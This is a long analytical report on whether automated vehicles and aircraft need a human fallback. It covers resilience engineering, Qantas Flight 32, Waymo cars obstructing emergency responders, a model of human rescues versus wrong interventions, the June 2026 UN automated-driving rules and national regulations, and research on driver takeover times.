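Supporters of human fallback also think the usual statistics are unfair to people. Investigators write a report when a person makes a fatal mistake, but if someone notices a fault and deals with it, the trip continues and usually nobody records it.

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, helped found *resilience engineering*, the study of how people and organisations keep things working when conditions change. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he contrasts two definitions of safety. Safety-I means that as few things as possible go wrong, so investigators study failures and often treat people as a hazard. Safety-II means that as many things as possible go right, so researchers also study ordinary work. If an operation fails once in 10,000 attempts, researchers could study the other 9,999 to learn how people adapt when instructions do not quite fit.

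According to Hollnagel, a resilient system can respond to events, monitor what may soon matter, learn from experience, and anticipate what could happen later. He applies these criteria to whole organisations, so a person's presence alone does not make a system resilient. A control room with excellent staff can still fail to meet them if its information is poor.

Road statistics illustrate the bias. Advocates of driverless cars often quote an NHTSA figure that attributes 94 per cent of crashes to drivers. As Cummings points out in IEEE Spectrum, NHTSA itself described the driver's error as "the last event in the crash causal chain" and warned against reading it as the cause. Poor lighting or a badly designed junction may have contributed. The figure also leaves out the crashes that drivers prevented by compensating for such conditions.

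Crash counts for automated cars similarly leave out some incidents. Between mid-June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems under its standing order on crash reporting. Blocking a fire engine without touching it does not count as a crash, nor does an incident in which a police officer has to get into a car and move it. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) answers the question of how often the cars had stopped unexpectedly by citing almost 600 reported incidents since driverless operations began, which officials thought was "likely a fraction" of the true number.

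Airlines have better data from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights and notes the problems that arise and what the pilots do about them, without any threat of discipline. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report by an expert group convened by American aviation authorities and industry, drew on these audits and on accident and incident reports. It found that pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of normal flights.

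In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook and colleagues at NASA (2019) compared how often pilots manage malfunctions with how often human error contributes to accidents. Over ten years, airlines made about 244 million jet flights and had 388 accidents. Assuming that 20 per cent of the flights involved a malfunction and that human error played a part in 80 per cent of the accidents, pilots managed roughly 49 million malfunctions, and human error contributed to about 310 accidents. Pilots therefore handled about 157,000 malfunctions successfully for every accident linked to human error.

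The count mixes trivial faults with serious ones, and a computer might also handle the faults that pilots resolve by reading out a checklist, so the count does not mean that pilots prevented 157,000 crashes for each one they helped cause. The 80 per cent figure has the same weakness as NHTSA's 94 per cent. Even so, the comparison shows how much routine work an aircraft without pilots would have to take over, which accident statistics alone would not reveal.

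### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments tore through the left wing, cut wiring and damaged the fuel, hydraulic, braking and flight-control systems. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2013) traced the failure to a badly made oil pipe, which had cracked and fed a fire inside the engine.

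The aircraft's monitoring system began listing faults, each with a procedure. The crew held the aircraft near Singapore and spent about 50 minutes working through the list. Meanwhile, one of the pilots went into the cabin to look at the damage. Another Qantas pilot, who was travelling as a passenger, pointed out the picture from the tail camera, which seemed to show fluid leaking from the left wing.

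Several fault messages called for moving fuel between tanks. The crew could not tell whether the fuel system was still intact, so they decided against further transfers. The procedures dealt with faults one at a time, whereas the crew were considering that a single damaged wing could be causing many of them. In his book *QF32* (2012), Captain Richard de Crespigny describes how he eventually began asking what still worked instead of what had failed.

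The crew then had to find out whether they could stop on the runway. The aircraft was well above its maximum landing weight and had lost part of its braking. When they entered the faults into the landing-performance program, it produced no answer. They reviewed their entries, removed those that applied only to a wet runway, and ran the program again. It calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare. Before the approach, they tested how well the damaged aircraft responded to the controls. During the approach, the autopilot disconnected more than once, and de Crespigny flew the last part by hand. He set two engines to a fixed thrust and controlled the speed with the third.

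The crew landed the plane about an hour and 45 minutes after the engine burst. Fuel was leaking near very hot brakes, and one engine would not shut down. They judged that sending hundreds of people down the escape slides was riskier than waiting, so they kept everyone on board until firefighters had made the area safer and stairs had arrived, and nobody was injured.

On this flight, backup systems kept the aircraft controllable, the autopilot did much of the flying while the crew worked, and the monitoring system identified faults that nobody could have found by looking. The automation could not recognize that one of its own procedures might be dangerous, or that a calculation it could not solve needed different inputs. Engineers could build both lessons into a later design, but if Koopman's argument is right, the next such emergency will involve a different combination of damage.

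### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

The strongest recent evidence from the road for keeping a human in reserve comes from driverless vehicles' encounters with the emergency services. Police officials in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco told PERF, an American police research organisation, that driverless vehicles struggle with irregular street closures and do not always respond properly to officers directing traffic.

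Early on Sunday 1 March 2026, an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin was blocked by a Waymo car that had stopped sideways across the road during a U-turn. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reconstructs what happened from a bystander's video. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the recording and scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo. He got into the car after another 30 seconds, and needed nearly a minute more to switch off the automation and drive it into a car park. The ambulance crew looked for another route. Austin's emergency medical service told Axios that there was no significant effect on patient care (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). Officials later said as many as five Waymo cars were in the way that night, according to a local news report in the AI Incident Database.

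Koopman, commenting on the incident, praised people's "amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation". In this case, the person muddling through was a police officer responding to a mass shooting. A day later, San Francisco's emergency-management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained at a public hearing that her city's responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for driverless cars, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waymo answered that responders had asked for the ability to move its cars and that it did not want this to become the default. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports that Carroll also described "backsliding" on problems that had been improving, in a private meeting with NHTSA. In one San Francisco incident, a caller to Waymo's emergency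 line waited 53 minutes.

Jonathan Morrison wrote to developers on 8 July 2026, after months of such incidents. He described a pattern of blocked ambulances and cars driving into emergency scenes, and rejected the excuse that these were rare "edge cases". He pointed out that human drivers who obstruct responders can face fines or jail, and called a vehicle that cannot deal safely with responders "a danger to the general public". NHTSA (2026) asked developers to present their solutions at meetings it would schedule by the end of July, and threatened to use its enforcement powers against those who failed to address significant safety concerns.

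The letter was not binding. Mondaq notes that it named no company and set no performance standard, and Axios observed at the time that NHTSA had not opened the safety investigation it often opens for similar concerns. On 30 July the agency announced a public docket for comments on updating its guidance on driverless vehicles, with emergency responders and remote assistance among the topics. It also allowed Zoox, another robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. City transport officials responded in September with NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), which recommends policies for deployment in urban areas.

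Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill with firmer requirements. Companies would have to run a 24-hour emergency hotline with a 30-second response standard. Authorities could order driverless vehicles out of an area for up to 72 hours, and the vehicles would have two minutes to comply. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum performance standards, with civil penalties for violations. Texas had already moved in June to require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

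Mullin's hotline relies on people, while his performance standards would apply to the vehicles. Whether a person could have helped in a given incident depends largely on whether the car had detected a problem. A car that has stopped because it detected one can wait for someone to sort it out. But if a car drives into a construction zone without detecting a problem, it won't request help, so only a person who is already watching could step in.

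| Situation | What a person could do | What better software could do |
|---|---|---|
| A car stops partway through a U-turn in front of an ambulance | A driver on board could finish the turn at once; anyone else has to gain control first | Finish or abandon the turn when a siren approaches |
| Firefighters need the space where a car has parked | Someone at the scene could move it, or tell a remote assistant where it should go | Follow simple gestures and move a short distance |
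| Something hides the officer who is directing traffic | An attentive driver would remember the officer | Remember the officer's last signal |
| A car enters a construction zone, or slows but does not stop for a flooded lane | Only someone already watching could intervene | Recognise the hazard and stop or avoid it |
| A car moves off while a school bus's lights are flashing | Only someone already watching could intervene | Obey a rule that engineers know in advance |

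The first two situations best support human fallback, since every scene is different and local knowledge matters. The last two give it little support, because designers knew about school buses, floods and roadworks long before self-driving cars existed. Keeping a person in reserve to catch such failures would excuse unfinished software.

### Whether the person in reserve can help

An obvious weakness in the argument is that it infers what a particular person will do from what people can do. To rescue a machine, someone must notice the problem, understand it and act in time. If an alert driver succeeds at each step nine times out of ten, given success at the one before, the rescue works about 73 per cent of the time. If distraction cuts the chance of noticing to one in two, it works about 40 per cent of the time, even if the driver is just as able to understand and act. A remote assistant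 may also have a poor view or several cars to deal with.

Flight 32 was unusually well placed. Five pilots were in the cockpit, including two experienced check captains, and they had plenty of fuel and almost two hours to respond, whereas a driver may have a few seconds.

It is also famous because it ended well. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying, and all 228 people on board died. Someone who cited only that flight could make an equally vivid case against human fallback. The incidents with driverless cars are also a selected sample, because a car that pulls aside for an ambulance doesn't make the news. Waymo's cars encounter active emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week in California, according to a company figure in Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles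 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*. Without a reliable count of how many go badly, nobody can say whether people would do better.

Defenders of human fallback reply that these failures often come from badly designed jobs. In 2013 Cummings and her colleagues reported that volunteers who had little to do while supervising simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours were distracted almost half the time. Resilience engineers would redesign such a job before blaming the volunteers.

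Advocates of human fallback rely partly on training, but it has to cover the right skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) describes a study of 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Their hand-flying had mostly held up, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Practice at steering would therefore do little for a safety driver who struggles to work out what has gone wrong.

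Another remedy is to give people some of the work back. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had volunteers perform simulated flying tasks while a computer monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. After the volunteers took over the gauges for ten minutes partway through, they became better at catching faults the computer later missed. This suggests that attention depends partly on how designers divide the work, although this was a laboratory task in which the computer failed far more often than a mature driving system would.

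Too much work is as harmful as too little. Air traffic authorities limit how many aircraft may enter a controller's sector, and a similar limit for people who support driverless cars would have to allow for times when many cars need help at once. Setting such limits and giving people enough to do between emergencies both cost money. A driverless taxi company saves money by employing fewer people than it has cars, so it has a strong incentive to avoid both.

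## The case for combining the two, and the rules that do so

Designers can combine a machine that copes alone with a person in reserve. In such a design, the machine must reach a safe state without help. People then work out why the vehicle stopped, get it moving again, and authorise exceptions to its normal rules.

Suppose a lorry has broken down in a narrow street with a solid line down the middle. A driverless car comes up behind it and stops on its own. The car would have to cross the line to continue, so a remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees that the other lane is clear and gives permission. If the assistant takes three minutes to answer, the passengers are annoyed and a queue forms, but the car does not hit anything while it waits.

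Other designs depend on a human response for their immediate safety, and they can be identified by what happens when nobody responds. The Level 2 systems covered by the UN rules on driver control assistance are one example. If a car using such a system drifts towards a barrier and the driver does nothing, the car may hit it. A test vehicle with a safety driver has the same weakness, as does a remotely driven car that cannot stop itself acceptably when the radio link fails.

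Human failure can still cause harm in a combined design. During the San Francisco blackout, slow human responses left Waymo's cars standing in traffic. A stopped car is usually much better than a collision, but it can still delay an ambulance. The argument for combining engineered predictability with human fallback is that people are more likely to succeed when they have minutes to think about a stopped car than when they have seconds to save a moving one.

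### When an extra person helps

People also make mistakes that the machine would not have made. A safety driver may grab the wheel from a car that was handling the situation correctly, or a remote assistant may approve a manoeuvre that the car was right to avoid. A simple test weighs these errors against the rescues:

- h is the number of hazards that the machine leaves unhandled per million miles.
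- r is the fraction of those hazards from which a person rescues it.
- w is the number of times per million miles that the person intervenes wrongly and causes harm.

Without the person, there are h harmful events per million miles. With a person who prevents a fraction r of those events and adds w new ones per million miles, there are h(1 − r) + w. If every event does equal harm, the person helps when h × r is greater than w. The numbers below are invented.

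| | h | r | w | Harmful events without a person | Harmful events with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early system | 10 | 0.6 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Mature system | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

The person halves the harm from the early system but increases the harm from the mature one by 60 per cent. A person reduces the early system's overall harm if they correct more than one in ten of its failures. With the mature system, even someone who corrected every failure would prevent only as much harm as they caused, unless they made fewer wrong interventions.

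There are two good reasons for the table's assumption that r falls as the machine improves. First, hazards become rarer. At an average of 50 miles per hour, a safety driver meets an unhandled hazard about once in 2,000 hours, or roughly one working year, in the early system, and about once in ten working years in the mature one. Few people stay ready for something they may meet three or four times in a career. Second, the remaining hazards are likely to be harder for a person to notice, because engineers tend to fix the obvious failures first. Every mile still offers a chance to intervene wrongly, so w need not fall along with h.

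These outcomes are not inevitable, because simulator training can give people practice at emergencies they rarely meet on the road, and designers can reduce w by limiting what a person can do. The result also depends on the assumption of equal harm. If a typical rescue prevents five times as much harm as a wrong intervention causes, the person helps even in the mature system, because 1 × 0.4 × 5 is 2, which is more than 1. This favours giving people powers that do little damage when misused, such as telling a car to stay where it is, which will usually be safer than steering it at speed.

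The calculation also treats r as fixed, although the same event can both create hazards and prevent people from dealing with them. A power cut, for example, may turn off traffic lights and disrupt the mobile network that connects cars to their remote assistants.

A surge in demand has a similar effect. Suppose a fleet makes 100 requests for help on each of 364 ordinary days, and staff answer 98 per cent of them in time. On the remaining day, a storm produces 10,000 requests, and staff answer only 30 per cent in time. The daily success rates average nearly 98 per cent, but staff answer only 83 per cent of all requests in time, and about nine in ten of the failures occur on the day of the storm. Multiplying the machine's ordinary failure rate by the staff's ordinary failure rate would badly underestimate the risk on that day.

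### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. They have much the same content but different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle and the other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that suits countries without such an approval system, including the United States.

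The United Nations (2026) issued the legal notice for Regulation No. 185 on 30 July and gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. An official of the UN working party quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* also expected January 2027, but Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reported that the regulation was expected to take effect in about a month.

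The GTR needs no such waiting period, but it does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start incorporating some or all of a new GTR into its own rules. A country that decides it cannot do so must give the reason in writing.

#### A safety case in place of a driving test

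Under both sets of rules, a manufacturer must run a *safety management system*, which is the organisation and procedures it uses to find and control risks throughout the life of the ADS. The manufacturer must test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the ADS is acceptably safe for its stated use. After approval, it must monitor the vehicles and report problems.

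Japan's representative said the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft GTR sets no single performance figure. The general benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*.

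This approach suits combined designs because a safety case can describe the machine and the people around it as one system, while no standard test could cover every possible arrangement. But it depends on assessors who can recognise a weak argument. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 had no matching assessment provisions. The motoring federation FIA supports the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

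#### What the user must do

The rules distinguish features that need a fallback user from those that do not, which roughly matches the division between Level 3 and Level 4. The vehicle must give a fallback user enough information to take over. An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157, covers the timing of such handovers for automated lane-keeping.

Before the ADS gives up control, it must determine whether the user is "suitably engaged". One sign is that they are looking at the area relevant to driving. Guidance proposed in April 2026 divides this area into zones such as the mirrors, windscreen and instrument display. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a user might need to have looked at one zone or several, depending on the situation.

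In the autumn of 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed changes to these provisions. They argued that the text did not clearly define when a handover begins, and that readers might think the ADS had to start one whenever the user asked.

Under their proposals, the car would suspend any entertainment that it had allowed only because the automation was on. It would then reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could take control back if the user was not driving safely. If the user was still not engaged when the time ran out, the car would end the handover and bring itself to a stop. If there was too little time for a handover, the car would not attempt one and would serve as the driver's fallback for those few seconds.

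#### "Mitigated" and "minimal" risk

Regulation No. 185 uses *mitigated risk condition* instead of *minimal risk condition*. The two terms mean the same thing for most purposes, but the newer one does not imply that the risk is as low as possible. The UK still listed the definition as an open question in September 2026.

It is harder to decide how good the stop has to be, and changing the adjective does not settle that. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop at once. Both stops are reasonable given the fault and the surroundings.

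Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) identifies an ambiguity in the older term. It can mean the best condition that a vehicle can reach given the limits of its ADS, its other equipment and the road (the *attainable* condition), or the condition it should reach given the equipment and the road, without allowing for the limits of the ADS (the *expected* condition).

Suppose a car has working steering and a clear shoulder beside it, but its software cannot change lanes during a fallback. Its attainable condition is a stop in the traffic lane, which falls short of its expected condition, a stop on the shoulder. If a crash had blocked the shoulder, stopping in the lane might satisfy both definitions.

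Guidance on the UN rules leans towards the attainable sense. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and the system's capabilities. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) is stricter, holding that every automated feature, with or without a fallback user, must aim for a safe location and obey traffic rules when it stops after leaving its domain.

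The expected sense makes a better safety standard, because under the attainable sense a manufacturer could excuse a dangerous stop by pointing out that its software could not have made a safer one.

#### Remote staff and police officers

The UN rules contain little about remote staff. According to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the draft regulation used the word "remote" 19 times but defined only *remote termination*, which means disabling an automated feature from a distance. The working group that wrote the rules listed remote assistance among the matters that the first version did not address.

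In October 2026 the UK proposed four categories: remote termination, remote assistance, remote driving and fleet management, in which staff observe but do not drive. It also suggested that the group might later write requirements for how an ADS must perform when the remote support it expects does not arrive. This is the central requirement of a combined design, but the first version of the rules does not spell it out for remote support.

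Guidance on police officers and others who direct traffic shows why the omission matters. An ADS must have strategies to detect and respond to their instructions, such as an instruction to pull over or move out of the way. But guidance the UK proposed in April 2026 would let manufacturers meet this need partly by other means, including remote intervention or letting the officer drive the car. By that standard, relying on a police officer to move a Waymo car out of an ambulance's way, as happened in Austin, would be part of an acceptable strategy. San Francisco officials had objected to their emergency crews being used this way.

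#### What manufacturers must report

Manufacturers must report certain events after their vehicles go on sale, including a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that this requirement does not cover cases where the vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way there. A stop that blocks the path of a fire engine could therefore count as a successful fallback in the records.

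Much of this may change. The guidance document, which adds no new obligations, could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Work on amending the rules has also begun, and UK officials want the amendments to cover what a vehicle must do after it has stopped.

### How five jurisdictions divide the work

Countries can write their own rules around the UN texts, and they assign quite different duties to people.

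| Jurisdiction | What the machine must do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Drive within its declared domain, reach a minimal risk condition by itself and pass type approval | Operators on board or at a distance are optional and may not take over the driving; for automated valet parking, a manual must define every role needed for safety |
| Germany | Reach a minimal risk condition by itself, including when the radio link fails, and reject dangerous instructions | A qualified "technical supervisor" must be available to approve manoeuvres, deactivate the system and contact passengers after a stop |
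| United Kingdom | Drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it in order to intervene immediately | A user-in-charge must respond to transition demands; a licensed operator oversees journeys that have no such user |
| United States | Meet federal equipment standards or obtain an exemption; there is no federal approval of how the ADS drives | No general federal rule defines a remote assistant's duties; states set their own conditions, and companies must report certain crashes |
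| China | Meet pilot conditions now, with a national rule based on the GTR but more detailed | A safety officer rides in the vehicle or, for fully automated taxis in approved areas, supervises it remotely |

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving comes closest to a pure combined design. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, suggest a manoeuvre and send the technical supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre and does not have to watch the car continuously. The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor proposes and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. In terms of the earlier test, the supervisor adds rescues and the car's check keeps w low.

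The EU approves fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). A manufacturer may include a remote operator in its safety concept, but the automated driving system must continue to do the driving. These vehicles have had to use a small-series scheme, which allows up to 1,500 registrations of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends the 2022 regulation and removes this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user.

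The parking rules show, on a small scale, how a car and people can share the work. The car may travel at no more than 30 km/h. If it detects that it is damaged or being misused, it must immediately enter a minimal risk condition. A driver may then switch it to manual control and drive it away. The operating manual must assign responsibility for each human task and include a strategy for unexpected incidents. This arrangement would be much harder to copy on a motorway, where stopping is more dangerous than it is at low speed in a car park.

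The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 builds the division into its definition of self-driving. A vehicle does not qualify if its safety requires somebody to monitor it and intervene immediately. A feature may hand over to a user-in-charge, but it must give them enough time to take over and deal safely with a user who does not respond. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so the detailed duties of licensed operators depend on later regulations.

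#### Exemptions and guidance in the United States

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but none specifies how well an ADS must drive.

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme that would have moved US regulation closer to an approval system. Companies would have submitted their safety cases and safety management to independent assessment. They would also have declared whether their vehicles still relied on people for the fallback, and the programme would have treated those vehicles as a separate category. NHTSA has withdrawn the proposal.

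NHTSA relies instead on exemptions for vehicles that cannot meet the equipment standards. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so it could not comply with rules written for a driver. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted it an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, the most the law normally permits. An exemption excuses a vehicle from particular standards, which is much narrower than approving its whole driving system. But NHTSA can attach operating conditions, which could cover remote staff as well as roads and speeds.

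NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and one proposed chapter covers remote assistance. The agency plans to release the drafts one at a time and will accept comments until 31 July 2027, though it may extend that deadline. Once final, the guidance still would not require a company to employ remote assistants or prove that its cars are safe without them.

Crash reporting, by contrast, is mandatory. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew the requirement in a modified form that it said would reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

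#### China's remote safety officers

China sets more explicit requirements for human fallback. Under trial guidance issued by its Ministry of Transport in December 2023, an automated vehicle carrying passengers should normally have a driver or safety officer on board. Fully automated taxis may use remote safety officers instead if the city government agrees, but there must be at least one officer for every three vehicles.

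China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the draft GTR with more detailed provisions. A fixed staffing ratio is easy to inspect and guarantees some capacity when many cars need help at once, which a safety case might leave out. But a ratio alone cannot show whether an officer has time to prevent a crash, and three cars operating normally may need less attention than one in a flooded street.

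### When the people hide the machine's weaknesses

The main criticism of combined designs is that they can conceal how much of their safety comes from people. Two fleets could each have one harmful event per million miles. The first operates without human help, and its automation fails to handle one hazard over that distance. The second's automation fails to handle ten. Its staff prevent harm in 95 per cent of those cases, which leaves 0.5 events, but their wrong interventions cause another 0.5.

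Judged by their crash figures, the two fleets are equally safe. Then a network fault reduces the second fleet's rescue rate to 30 per cent. Even if its staff make no more wrong interventions, the second fleet now has 7.5 harmful events per million miles, while the first still has one. A regulator who had seen only the crash figures would have had no warning of this.

The SAE levels do not prevent this. A company can describe a car as Level 4 because it is designed to perform its own fallback, even if remote staff often help it avoid danger by correcting how its software has interpreted a scene. The company need not be dishonest. Staff may begin by answering occasional questions about blocked lanes, and as the car encounters new situations, engineers may gradually come to rely on the answers for safety without anyone deciding that they should.

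One proposed remedy is to make companies declare every human task and then test the system with that task left undone. A declaration would state what prompts the person to act, what they can see, what they may tell the car to do, how long they have, and what the car does if they never reply. The EU already requires something like the first half of this for valet parking, and the UK's suggestion for when remote support is missing would add part of the second half.

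For a car that requests confirmation at a dark traffic signal, testers could first withhold the answer, check that the car remains safe, and record how long it blocks the junction. Next, they could delay the answer until the scene has changed, to check that the car does not act on outdated permission. They could also give a wrong answer, such as permission to cross in front of a bus, and check that the car rejects it. Finally, they could simulate a thousand cars requesting confirmation at the same time, because a test of one car would miss the problem that Waymo had in San Francisco.

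If the car becomes dangerous when nobody answers, the person is performing a safety function, so the company should have to prove that the person can do it reliably. If the car merely waits, the person is restoring service, and regulators can limit how long the car may block the road. Both kinds of work may be worth having, but they require different evidence.

Testing without people has its own limits. An unproven car should not be tested on a public road without a safety driver, so the riskiest tests have to take place on a track or in simulation, which may not include the situations that matter. These tests also measure only what the machine can do alone, so to estimate r and w, the company still has to test its staff at work, including during long quiet shifts and sudden surges.

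A software update can also make a declaration outdated. Regulators could check for this by comparing the declaration with the company's logs of when staff contacted the cars and what the cars did in response. If staff regularly answer questions that the declaration does not mention, the company has either given staff a new safety task or failed to notice that they already had one.

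## Can a driver take over in time?

In a Level 3 car, the human fallback is a driver who may be watching a film when the transition demand comes. Psychologists had doubts about this kind of job decades before anyone sold such a car. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) looked mainly at industrial process plants, where designers often regarded the operator as unreliable and automated as much of the work as they could. Operators were left with the tasks designers could not automate, including most emergencies, and no longer did the everyday work that had kept them in practice.

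Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who takes over may overcorrect and make the plant oscillate. Unused knowledge also becomes harder to recall. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that people about to run a plant by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who must act within seconds of an alarm doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job also requires more skill than normal.

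Researchers have names for the main problems:

- *Vigilance decrement* is the decline in people's ability to notice rare events the longer they watch for them. Bainbridge cites experiments by Mackworth (1950) and puts the limit at about half an hour, even for highly motivated people, when very little happens on the display.
- *Situation awareness* means knowing what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.
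- *Automation complacency* means checking a machine too little because it has usually been right.

Level 2 drivers and safety drivers have to watch the road continuously, which can make them bored and complacent. Level 3 drivers do not have to watch the road, but if they have not been watching, they have little situation awareness when they are told to take over.

Bainbridge's advice depends on how much time there is. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she recommends a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the plant should not be built.

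### A handover under UN Regulation No. 157

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the main international rule for Level 3 handovers, covers automated lane-keeping on roads with a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes by themselves during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

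Suppose the driver is watching a film on the car's own screen when the car detects roadworks that it can't handle.

1. The car has already been checking that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. At least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, must have shown this within the last 30 seconds. If they have not, the car warns the driver, and after 15 seconds at most it issues a transition demand.
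2. On detecting the roadworks, the car issues a transition demand with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It stops the film and keeps driving. It may slow down, but it should not normally stop.
3. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and include vibration.
4. The driver takes hold of the wheel. The car checks that the driver is attentive, for example by confirming that they are looking mainly at the road ahead, and then switches the automation off.
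5. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. It turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

The ten seconds are therefore the minimum wait before an ordinary stop begins, and the driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. If the car holds its speed until then and brakes at 4 m/s² in its lane, it covers these distances:

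| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds at constant speed | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking to a standstill | 35 m in about 4 s | 163 m in about 9 s |
| Total | about 200 m | about 525 m |

When an event is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the takeover demand early enough to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, that means at least half a kilometre before the event. If the event could not be known in advance, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

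After a severe failure of the automation or the vehicle, such as a loss of power or a brake failure, the car may begin to stop immediately instead of waiting ten seconds. Under the regulation, a car in this state may no longer meet all the requirements, but it should still aim to allow a safe handover.

If a collision is imminent, the car must make an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. The regulation defines a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid it. At 130 km/h, a car braking at 5 m/s² needs about 130 metres to stop, which it would cover in 3.6 seconds without braking. If a stationary obstacle first appears closer than 130 metres, the automation has to deal with it before the transition demand is required to escalate.

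So the regulation already follows much of Bainbridge's advice. It assigns the fastest emergencies to the machine and slower problems to the driver, and requires the car to stop automatically if the driver does nothing. But it provides no way to check whether a driver who has looked up at the road has understood what is happening there.

### How long drivers take

The largest body of evidence comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019). They collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each study timed drivers from a warning, or from a critical event on the road, until they braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

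Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s slower |
| A visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |
| An audible warning instead of a purely visual one | 1.41 s faster |
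| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |

The results for closed eyes and audible warnings rest on five or fewer studies. The result in the last row arises because people who have more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their position. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that designers should not simply aim for the fastest response.

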